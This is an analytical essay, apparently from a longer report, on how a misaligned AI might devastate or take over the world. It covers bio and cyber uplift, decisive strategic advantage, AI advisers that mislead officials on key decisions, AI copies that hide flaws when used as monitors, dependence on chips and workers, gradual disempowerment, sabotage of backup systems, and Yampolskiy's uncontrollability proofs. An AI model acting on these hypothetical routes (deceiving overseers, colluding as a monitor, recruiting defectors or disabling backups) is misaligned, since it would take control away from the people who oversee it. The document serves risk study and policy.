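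Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about 2026 models, and it does not cover trained scientists, who already have practical laboratory skills.

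Later assessments by developers are more worrying. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Its assessment is compatible with the trial, because well-resourced groups have staff and equipment that beginners lack. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders cannot check its judgement as easily as a randomised trial.

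Both kinds of evidence concern AI helping people who want its help. A misaligned AI would have no body, so for physical work it would need robots, willing allies or people it had deceived about the purpose of their work. An AI that knew more biology than any expert would still need to get access to robots or win people's trust.

### Defenders with the same AI

Defenders can use AI too. When AISI used several leading models to examine its own systems, every model found weaknesses worth repairing. Defenders also have some advantages over attackers, since they can search their own systems before an attack and disconnect a machine if they have to. But *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of using such models in its own cyber defence, cautions that a high test score does not necessarily carry over to real use, so the gap between tests and practice limits defenders as well as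 attackers.

Finding a flaw is useful only if somebody repairs it. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh advised dealing with flaws within hours instead of days, and taking old systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them. He acknowledged that this advice was not new. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites the NCSC's annual review, which found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts. Many organisations have left such weaknesses in place for years, so a better tool for finding more may not help them much.

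Attackers may be adapting faster than defenders. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Reports can rise because victims get better at recognising AI, and the NCSC's figures do not measure attacks by misaligned AIs acting for themselves. Still, a jump of that size makes it hard to believe that AI has helped both sides equally.

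If the attacker is a misaligned AI, another copy of the same model is hard to trust as a defender, just as it is hard to trust as a monitor. When asked to list a network's flaws, the copy may leave out the one most useful to the attacker.

Even when both sides have equal AI, one may also be able to act faster than the other. A company can send out a software fix in an afternoon, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections, and better thinking shortens only some of that work. An AI with the same superhuman lead in both fields could therefore be a manageable danger in cyberattack and a catastrophic one in biology.

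### Which combinations would allow an AI to rule

Dominating the world takes a different combination of abilities from devastating it. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines such an advantage more strictly than Bostrom does. An actor has one if it can keep developing its own technology while stopping everyone else from developing anything stronger, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so.

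Suppose an AI attacks 20 vital systems in different countries and has an independent 10% chance of success against each. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is 88%, and one success may be enough for an AI that only wants to destroy. An AI that wants to rule might have to succeed against all 20 before anyone could respond. Even with a 90% chance against each, it would have only a 12% chance of doing so. The example exaggerates the difference, since an AI could retry some attacks and one flaw might give it access to several systems. But a large improvement in ability can still leave an AI much better at destruction than at domination.

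Biological attack is the clearest case of an ability that would not be enough on its own. It could kill tens of millions of people, but it would not give an AI control over the survivors. Cyberattack alone could bring an AI money, secrets and computing power, or do great damage. But victims can disconnect and rebuild, so breaking into a country's networks is not enough to govern it. Persuasion comes closer, because anyone whom soldiers and officials obey does not need to defeat them, but it is slow, and other people can argue back.

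Combining cyberattack with persuasion seems more promising for an AI that wants to rule. The AI would learn from stolen messages whom to approach and what each person wanted or feared. A recruit inside an organisation could then provide access that hacking could not. Unlike a biological attack, this approach would preserve the institutions and workers that the AI intended to use. But it would be difficult on a world scale, because the AI would have to manage thousands of relationships without being discovered and cope with governments it had not captured. That again would require broad competence as well as two exceptional skills.

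Retaliation is another obstacle. Pimpale explains that a nuclear power deters attack as long as its leaders are willing to strike back, have weapons that would survive a first strike, and can inflict a punishment that matters to the attacker. An attacker must remove at least one of these conditions. Even an AI with no cities or citizens to lose could be punished, because bombs could destroy the data centres and power stations it needed. The threat would be weak only if people did not know where the AI was running, or could not hit it without destroying themselves.

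An actor's willingness to use an advantage can matter as much as the size of the advantage. According to Pimpale, in the late 1940s and early 1950s only the United States had both practical nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, but President Eisenhower was appalled by the number of people such a war would kill. An AI without such scruples might take over with an advantage that a democratic government would never use. It would therefore need less ability to take over, though it would still have to control what remained afterwards.

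Pimpale also distinguishes capabilities that work as open threats from those that work only while secret. A state can announce that it has nuclear weapons and get its way without firing them. A hidden route into an enemy's computers loses its value once the enemy knows about it, so its owner has to use it to gain anything. An AI that relied on secret advantages would therefore be more likely to do actual harm than one strong enough to threaten openly, and it might do so even if it didn't want to.

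An AI able to cause a catastrophe but not to take control could still make it easier for another AI to take over later. Sotala describes a period of global turbulence that strains existing institutions and makes cooperation and long-term planning harder. A second misaligned AI would then face weaker opposition.

### Power that people hand over

An AI doesn't have to seize a powerful position if people give it one. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) lists several reasons why they might. A company may put an AI in charge because its competitors have done so. Developers may wrongly believe that they have made the AI safe, or think it unethical to confine it. Someone who is dying may accept a dangerous AI's help because the alternative looks worse. A government losing a war could reason the same way and put its whole country at risk.

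Fear of expensive mistakes might hold companies back from automating, but Sotala expects it to restrain established firms more than new ones with less to lose. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million, yet firms still trust programs with enormous sums. Military commanders also face pressure to automate, because some decisions leave no time for discussion. Sotala cites missile defences that give a human operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which may be too little time for a meaningful choice.

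An AI can also gain power while officially only giving advice. Suppose its advice to a ministry has been better than the staff's own for years, and acting on it has become routine. An official who disagrees would have to explain why she knew better than a system that is nearly always right. Sotala, citing Bostrom and Yudkowsky, notes that bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame, and following the AI would protect them even better.

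A simple calculation shows how strong this pressure could be. Say the official gains 1 unit of credit if she overrules the AI and turns out to be right, and loses 10 units if she turns out to be wrong. Nobody blames her for following the advice. If *p* is the chance that she is right, overruling the AI benefits her only when

*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above about 0.91.

She would therefore follow advice that she thought was 90% likely to be wrong. The AI would not have to persuade her of anything, and the only superhuman ability it would need is being reliably better than the staff at one kind of decision. It could give honest advice nearly all the time and mislead her only on decisions that mattered to its own goal.

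This is the easiest route for an AI of limited ability, but it works only while people continue to obey the AI. They may notice bad advice, particularly if officials regularly ask a second AI from a different developer. The AI's influence would also fall far short of controlling the world if it advised only a single ministry or company. It would come much closer if rival governments all relied on the same model, since it could influence each side's decisions about the other.

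The ministry can also change the official's incentives. If she lost only 1 unit for being wrong, instead of 10, she would benefit from overruling the AI whenever she thought she was more likely than not to be right. An institution that wants its staff to be able to refuse an AI's advice has to forgive them some of the times they refuse it and the AI turns out to be right.

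## How AI depends on people, and people on AI

An AI that ruled through its advice would need officials to follow that advice. With today's technology, any AI would also need people to keep its computers running. This dependence protects humanity from extinction much better than from takeover, and it may not last. People are also coming to depend on AI, and they could lose power as a result even if no AI ever attacked them.

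### Why killing everyone would be suicide for an AI

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, answers that if this happened to a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too.

AI runs on electricity from power stations that people operate. Those stations have many parts that can break, and other people make the replacements. Chips also wear out, and AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most advanced AI, at about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step, scattered around the world. Much of what their engineers know is unwritten. They learned it from colleagues and experience,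 and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

An AI might work out how to do all of this by itself. But if it killed everyone and then found that it couldn't make a working chip, it would have nobody to ask. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have reason to test its skills first, and AI Impacts thinks people would notice this more easily than deception. It is much easier to tell whether a very capable AI is running its own chip factory than whether it is lying about its aims.

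This is a good point about an AI that prepares in secret, but companies may run the tests themselves, in the open. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because automation would make production faster and cheaper. People would then see AI becoming able to operate without them and regard this as good business.

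The argument also assumes that the AI cares whether it survives. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do the same. An AI that did want to survive might still kill everyone because it mistakenly believed it could manage alone.

### Living on the chips that already exist

A reader of the AI Impacts essay complained that it never looks at the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial solutions. One would be to use what people left behind. The AI would not need a chip factory immediately if it could run on existing chips for, say, 30 years while it learned to make new ones.

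Suppose it starts with a million chips that last six years on average, the middle of the range above, and that an old chip is as likely to fail in the coming year as a new one. The share still working after *t* years is then e^(−*t*/6).

| Years after the last new chip | Share still working | Chips left of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 37% | 368,000 |
| 10 | 19% | 189,000 |
| 20 | 3.6% | 36,000 |
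| 30 | 0.7% | 6,700 |

An AI that ran all its chips at once would therefore lose nearly all of them. But it could keep some as spares. A million chips with an average life of six years provide six million chip-years. Spread evenly over 30 years, that is enough to keep about 200,000 chips running the whole time, as long as the spares do not deteriorate in storage. Running the chips more gently might also help. If that doubled their average life to 12 years, about 8% would last 30 years even if they all ran at once, and by using spares the AI could keep 400,000 running.

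Assuming a constant failure rate may be too favorable to the AI. If chips wear out with age, most will fail at around the same time and almost none will last 30 years in continuous use. On the other hand, owners often replace a chip because a better one has come out, so a chip might physically last much longer than six years.

Even the pessimistic figure of 0.7% might leave many AIs running. Epoch AI's latest estimate was that the world's hardware could run 33 to 171 million at once, and 0.7% of that is about 220,000 to 1.2 million. Losing the chip factories would therefore not destroy an AI that held much of the world's hardware. Power and repair are more urgent problems, because even new chips need electricity. Somebody would have to fetch fuel, mend the cooling pumps and replace failed chips. To do this without people, the AI would probably need many thousands of capable robots from the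 start, and a way to build more when those broke.

### Self-sufficient AI

An AI that relied on salvaged chips would still gradually run out of working hardware. Cotra uses a stricter test, under which an AI population is self-sufficient if it has the chips, factories, power supply and robots to keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the buildings and power stations that the chips need. When one source of materials ran out, it would have to find another.

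An AI could fail this test even if it knew how to maintain the power grid. If people were still doing that work by hand when they died, the AI might have too few robots in place to replace them.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate between Cotra, who works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. Lee thinks this is far too soon. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening.

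Part of the disagreement between Lee and Cotra is about robots' bodies. Lee points out that the human hand has many touch sensors and very fine control, whereas robots that can dance still struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that software is the bigger problem. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and better software might make them useful. Lee accepts that clumsy hands would matter less if robots were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs.

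He worries more about reliability. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is not worth having. Even after someone builds a good prototype, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million to a billion robots that could replace people.

How long robots last is as important as how many of them factories can make. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They will have made about 10 million after ten years and will pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. If the robots last, this is roughly the speed that Cotra's argument requires, provided that 10 million or so are enough. But if each robot lasts only a week, the 5 million made in the tenth year will mean that fewer than 100,000 are working at any one time.

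Lee supports his caution with cases he has reported on. Six years before the exchange, he wrote that small delivery robots from the company Starship seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well, and the company has grown, but they are still not everywhere. The driverless taxi company Waymo has working technology but will still need years to expand. Both cases show how slowly businesses put machines to work when profits are thin and regulators have to approve. An AI that had already taken power would need neither profit nor approval, so it might build robots that no company would. It would still need factories, though, and at first people to work in them.

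Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten know-how. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because automating it is profitable, particularly as the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC cannot keep up with demand. She also expects AIs to get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Lee doubts that replacing the staff would make a chip factory much more productive, and the interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that many suppliers further up the chain have less reason to automate than TSMC.

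An AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects but nobody knows how to build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch.

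Much of this depends on the last 1% of the work. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs while a person does the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. A company would call that almost complete automation, but if no people were left, every production line would stop at the missing step. Neither forecast is based on a measurement of how much of this work remains. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and record what people still do at each stage.

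### Whether workers could bring an AI down

If an AI took power while it still needed millions of workers, they could in principle end its rule by stopping work, but they would first have to know that they were working for it. A technician at a power station supplies homes, hospitals and data centres through the same cables, and cannot tell which part of the electricity keeps a hostile AI running. If the AI acted through ordinary companies that paid wages on time, most of their staff would have no reason to suspect anything.

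Workers who did know would have to act together. Suppose a power station has 100 operators and needs 60 to run. If 30 of them strike, the station keeps running and the strikers lose their pay. It stops only if at least 41 strike, so each operator has a reason to join only if she expects at least 40 others to join. An AI that controlled their telephones could read their plans or send false messages that the strike was off.

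Strikers would also have to resist offers of money, lies and threats. The AI could offer the most money to the people it found hardest to replace. It could tell everyone else that the strikers wanted to cut off the hospitals, and a strike that stopped the electricity would in fact harm many people.

Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled, which has given those people some influence. States have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need was a key reason states became more responsive. Even autocrats need most people to tolerate them, but many have ruled for decades over people who wanted them gone. This dependence has led to schools and legal rights more reliably than to the removal of rulers, so an AI that needed workers might treat them well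 and still stay in power.

### Thousands of workers or tens of millions

Workers' influence would depend heavily on how many of them the AI needed. Cotra proposes a milestone that would come before full self-sufficiency, when a thousand people without special skills could keep a population of AIs running. These people would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AIs' instructions. She assumes millions of robots would do most of the physical work and people would fill the gaps.

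Lee thinks something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes people would refuse to live that way. But he expects it to take tens of millions of people. Somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, somebody has to be there. He argues that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI would not need people, because it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. When Cotra pressed him, he said he did not know whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people.

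An AI that needs 20 million people has to win over or coerce about one person in 400 worldwide, but if it needs 10,000, that falls to one in 800,000. Cotra therefore thinks that a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes an important part of takeover scenarios once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds. Lee's point about geography is still an objection, because volunteers in Ohio can't work at a mine in Chile unless the AI can move them there.

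Earpieces would also weaken the workers who remained. An engineer can bargain if only she knows how to keep a chip-making machine running, because nobody can replace her quickly. Once the AI can pass on the same knowledge through an earpiece, it can replace her with almost anyone. Workers could therefore lose most of their bargaining power while the AI still needed millions of them.

For now, AI's dependence on people is a strong protection against human extinction. An AI that wanted to survive and understood its position would not kill everyone before it was self-sufficient, though a reckless or mistaken one might. This dependence protects humanity as a whole better than it protects any one person. Twenty million workers are only 0.25% of the world's population, and even counting the farmers, doctors and teachers they would rely on, an AI might need far fewer people than are now alive.

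AI's dependence on people offers much less protection against takeover. Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep firm control while they still needed people for key physical tasks. The lack of good robots is therefore a poor reason to expect that takeover is far away. However, an AI that meant to keep power would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, and people could watch for the visible ones.

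### How people could lose power without an attack

The need for human labour restrains companies and governments as well as hostile AIs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose this influence through ordinary competition, without any AI seeking power, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike. These systems also need human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly for too long. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Even terrible governments relied on people, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

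In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make what people want. If AI does the work, most of that income no longer goes to workers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to listen to its citizens. A general strike by workers who produce 60% of a country's income is an emergency, but if they produced only 5%, the government could wait for them to give up.

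The effects on culture are harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them. If AIs can write, spread and refine ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy human followers. People who get their news and companionship from AI may also find it harder to agree on what has gone wrong.

The competition that pushes companies to put AI in charge could keep automation going, because the winners can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising that make further automation easier. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete, so workers might feel better off until shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

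In a hypothetical country, an AI decides who gets electricity when supplies are short. It does this better than the engineers did, so the grid company stops hiring engineers and universities stop training them. Data centres pay more for power than households do, and taxes on data centres come to fund most of the state. One cold winter, the AI favours the customers who pay most, as instructed. Voters are furious and the minister wants to help them, but the state cannot pay pensions without those taxes, and nobody is left who can run the grid by hand.

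The AI in this example never lies or breaks a rule, and it does not have to be cleverer than a good engineer. That is why Kulveit and colleagues warn that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough. The process would spread through a whole economy only if AI could do most jobs better or more cheaply than people, which would require cheap, roughly human-level AI. Superintelligence would speed up the process but isn't necessary.

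In the milder of two possible outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they decide less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. People would have agreed to every step toward either outcome but never to the outcome itself, so either would be a takeover in the sense used here once nobody, including the companies' owners, could reverse it.

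Oil-rich countries give a rough idea of how much a state's need for its citizens matters. Several of them allow their people little say in government, which fits the argument that states listen to citizens because they need them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may still respect their votes if its institutions are already strong, at least while people staff its courts, police and army.

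### How small failures could add up to a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to catastrophe. It contrasts "decisive" risk, in which something like a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society over time until an event it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

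Her example is set in 2040. AI-made fakes have distorted public debate so badly that people can hardly agree on facts. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely and lose their trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance, a government that its citizens distrust will struggle to manage a blackout.

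Moderate damage can become very dangerous when it weakens several safeguards at once. Suppose a country has four independent safeguards against a food crisis, and each has a 10% chance of failing when needed. All four would fail together in one crisis out of 10,000. If years of disruption raise each chance to 50%, all four would fail in one crisis out of 16. A fivefold increase in each safeguard's chance of failure therefore makes total failure 625 times as likely. If the safeguards also rely on the same AI, they may fail together even more often.

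Kasirzadeh offers her scenario as a thought experiment and does not estimate how likely it is. It ends in collapse, whereas under gradual disempowerment the economy may thrive while people lose their influence over it. After such a collapse, AI would probably hold no more power than people did, so people would have lost control permanently without a takeover.

### Whether people would let it happen

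Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, society slides towards disaster in them with hardly any opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

Jedlička gives historical examples of workers resisting new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union regulates more strictly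 and protects workers more strongly, and the Chinese state tightly controls how companies use AI. This counts against Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent.

This is the most serious objection to the gradual accounts, because those accounts depend on trends continuing for many years, and people have often interrupted such trends. In the electricity case, for example, voters would probably have complained long before the last engineer retired, and a politician would probably have promised to keep the engineers on.

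But resistance has to come while people are still needed, and even then it can fail. The writers' strike had leverage because the studios still needed writers. The Luddites lost even though the mills still needed workers, and Jedlička himself says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. If AI could do nearly all the work, a strike would achieve little, and a government with AI-run police might not have to fear a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues can also reply that those who hold back will lose ground to those who do not. Differences between countries would protect people only if the cautious ones could keep up or defend themselves against the others.

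Resistance is not always peaceful either. Jedlička expects AI to divide society into people who depend on it for their living and people it has pushed aside, and thinks the conflict between them could be severe. If he is right, people are less likely to lose power gradually without a fight, but they could still fight each other over AI and lose control that way. Gradual disempowerment is best seen as a possibility if people organise too late.

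### What recovery would require

People who resisted successfully would still have to run their society with less AI, or with different AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that their recovery depends on whether they can do this, with institutions at every level able to absorb failures, reset and rebuild. The paper defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and AI far below superintelligence can cause this.

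The Swedish payments company Klarna is a small example. According to Chin and colleagues, Klarna used an AI assistant that reportedly did the work of 700 customer service staff. In its first month it handled 2.3 million conversations, and settled routine questions in under two minutes, compared with eleven for a person. Then the quality of service fell, especially in unusual cases, and the company promised to hire people again. Klarna could reverse its decision because there were still people who knew how to do the work. If every company had made the same choice 20 years earlier, there might have been few such people left to hire.

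Skills can fade much faster than that. Chin and colleagues cite experiments in which people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that the researchers then removed without warning. Those who had used the assistant then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had it. This was a short-term effect on a simple task, so it is weak evidence about engineers with years of training. But it suggests that an organisation should not assume its staff can take over from an AI merely because they used to do the job.

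Staff can also be present without exercising any control. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea ran an advertising slogan, reportedly written with AI, that many people took as mocking the victims of a 1980 massacre. According to Chin and colleagues, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. Such an institution formally has human oversight but would be slow to notice an AI going wrong.

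Dependence on a few suppliers makes recovery even harder. In late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied an estimated 88% of the language-model services that businesses built into their own software. If one of their models failed or turned hostile, the organisations that used it could not easily help each other. Chin and colleagues suggest copying the rules for very large banks, which must hold larger reserves the more damage their failure would do. They also recommend that organisations hand work to AI in small, reversible steps and keep a plan for working without it.

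Such backup plans cost money every year and may never be needed, so the competition that drives automation also pushes companies to drop them. They are also less reliable after an attack than after an accident, because a hostile AI that knew about a backup could sabotage it first or persuade its owners that they no longer needed it. A backup would be most useful against such an AI if people had practised running it with the AI switched off and the AI had no access to it.

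## Yampolskiy's case that a superintelligence cannot be controlled

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones, so no barrier would keep a superintelligence out of people's backup systems forever. This is the most ambitious argument that people could not regain control, because he means it to rule out every possible safeguard.

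Yampolskiy begins with the burden of proof. Hundreds of papers a year assume that people can control highly capable machines, but nobody has proved that they can. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, an article for general readers in Daily Philosophy, he writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it. He quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that early failures to solve a problem are poor evidence that it is impossible, unless they produce a proof. Yampolskiy therefore tries to supply proofs of impossibility. He also collects impossibility results and expert opinions from more than a dozen fields, from economics to astronomy, although most need further argument before they show anything about AI.

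The strength of Yampolskiy's claim varies across his work. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), the journal version, states that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". The 2020 paper concludes that no design for a controllable superintelligence exists. According to Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Controlled?*, his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, adds that partial controls would not be enough. His proofs mainly address the lack of full control, which is very different from a permanent loss of control.

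### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. A solution has to keep people safe, leave them the final say over what the system does, and keep the system useful. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says, "Please stop the car!"

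| Kind of control | What the car does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the motorway | The passenger |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder | The passenger, while the AI chooses how |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop | The AI, from what it thinks the passenger wants |
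| Delegated | Does not wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from a workout | The AI |

A car under explicit control may kill its passenger by obeying an order given at the wrong moment. Under delegated control, the AI decides everything. Yampolskiy compares people in that position to babies, whose parents look after them but remain in charge. He concludes that an AI could protect people or respect their wishes, but not both.

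The tension is real, but these categories leave out whether people can reverse a decision. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate can still choose a different surgeon next year. Likewise, an AI that runs the electricity supply without consulting anyone has not taken over if people can remove it. Yampolskiy recommends an "undo" button in case people put AI in charge and regret it, which makes sense only if they could sometimes reverse that decision. He also grants that losing control to an AI would not necessarily threaten human existence.

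He also objects to a form of delegated control that Yudkowsky once proposed, in which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured together for longer. Yampolskiy answers that these improved people might be so unlike today's that the AI would serve them at the expense of everyone now alive. They might even decide that having children is wrong, and so choose extinction. More generally, he argues that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from people, because one with the same values would not be very useful. That does not follow, because an adviser can share people's values and still be useful by knowing more than they do. A good doctor shares her patient's wish to be healthy and knows more about how to achieve it.

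### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy's proof about explicit control uses a paradox. If someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!", it can obey only by disobeying, so it fails to follow orders whatever it does. He modelled the argument on the sentence "This sentence is false" and on the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that some mathematical statements are unprovable.

Yampolskiy starts from the premise that an AI under explicit control obeys every order, and argues that at least one order makes this impossible. This shows that nothing, whatever its intelligence, can obey every order that anyone could put into words. A soldier couldn't obey the same order, and neither could a simple program that takes typed commands, but nobody concludes that soldiers and simple programs are beyond control.

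An AI could instead reply that the order makes no sense and wait for another one. People would still have the control they most needed if the AI stopped whenever they told it to. The paradox does not affect that order, or the few others that would matter most during an attempted takeover.

Yampolskiy offers no comparable proof for implicit and aligned control. He treats them as compromises that give up some safety for control, or some control for safety. He allows that people could sacrifice some of an AI's capability, keep some control, and get a very beneficial system with "only a limited degree of risk". His conclusion that no controllable design exists must therefore apply only to complete control, or only to AIs whose capabilities nobody has limited.

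### Predicting, explaining and verifying

Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could predict them all, she could also make them herself, and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

Yampolskiy accepts that, despite the proof, people might still predict such a system's behaviour better than by guessing. They can also be sure of some things, just as Magnus Carlsen's opponents know that his rook will not move diagonally. A safeguard depends more on predicting what an AI cannot do than on predicting each of its decisions.

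Few rules limit what an AI can do in open-ended work. Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification podcast that a developer can test a flight-booking program for known mistakes, such as a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive, but cannot know what to test for in an AI that invents new physics. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that squirrels planning to kill humans would never think of the methods humans could devise. These are good reasons to expect surprises from a superintelligence. A surprise attack is harder to stop, but some defences, such as cutting off the power, do not require knowing the attacker's plan.

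Yampolskiy also argues that humans could not understand any completely accurate explanation of some of a superintelligence's decisions. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and other possible minds have many more, so a person cannot have a separate mental state for each state of such a mind.

The counting is correct, but a person can understand something without having a separate thought for each of its states. A child can understand a row of light switches, even one long enough to have more possible settings than a brain has states. A summary that leaves out nearly everything about an AI's reasoning might still reveal that the AI is hiding copies of itself. The harder problem is knowing whether to trust the summary. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that researchers may find a part of a network that responds to faces without learning how the whole network reaches its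 decisions.

Verification means checking that a system will behave as it should. A proof of safety may contain mistakes, and it relies on a model of the world that may be wrong. An AI that rewrites itself needs a new proof for every version, and a hardware fault could make a system unsafe even if its proof is correct. Yampolskiy concludes that we can at best hope for a system that is probably safe. He is right, but bridges and aeroplanes are also only probably safe, so the important question is how high that probability can be.

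He also argues that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. If so, people would need one well-controlled superintelligence before they could build another. He supports this with a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which states that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He infers that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But a crude control can work without being the best possible. A circuit breaker, for example, cuts the current whatever the fault, and contains no model of any fault. A superintelligence might try to disable the breaker, but the theorem does not show that it would succeed.

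### Why no program can detect every harmful program

A more rigorous result comes from computability theory, the study of which problems programs can solve. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues imagine that people have locked a superintelligence in a perfectly secure environment and want to know whether they can safely let it out. These people would like a program that could decide whether any other program will harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no such program can exist.

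Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program, running on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Roughly, if one could, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop. The second program would then run for ever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop otherwise, so the prediction would always be wrong.

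Alfonseca and colleagues then show that detecting harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Assume that a program called Harm can always decide correctly whether running a program on an input will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and run *T* in isolation so that it cannot harm anyone itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
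4. HaltHarm harms people if *T* stops on *I*, and otherwise it does not.
5. By examining HaltHarm, Harm would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

None of these steps depends on intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a computer can run, but an ordinary laptop can do that too, within the limits of its memory. They acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. People are still confident, for practical purposes, that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues say it is not obvious whether people could be as confident about a superintelligence.

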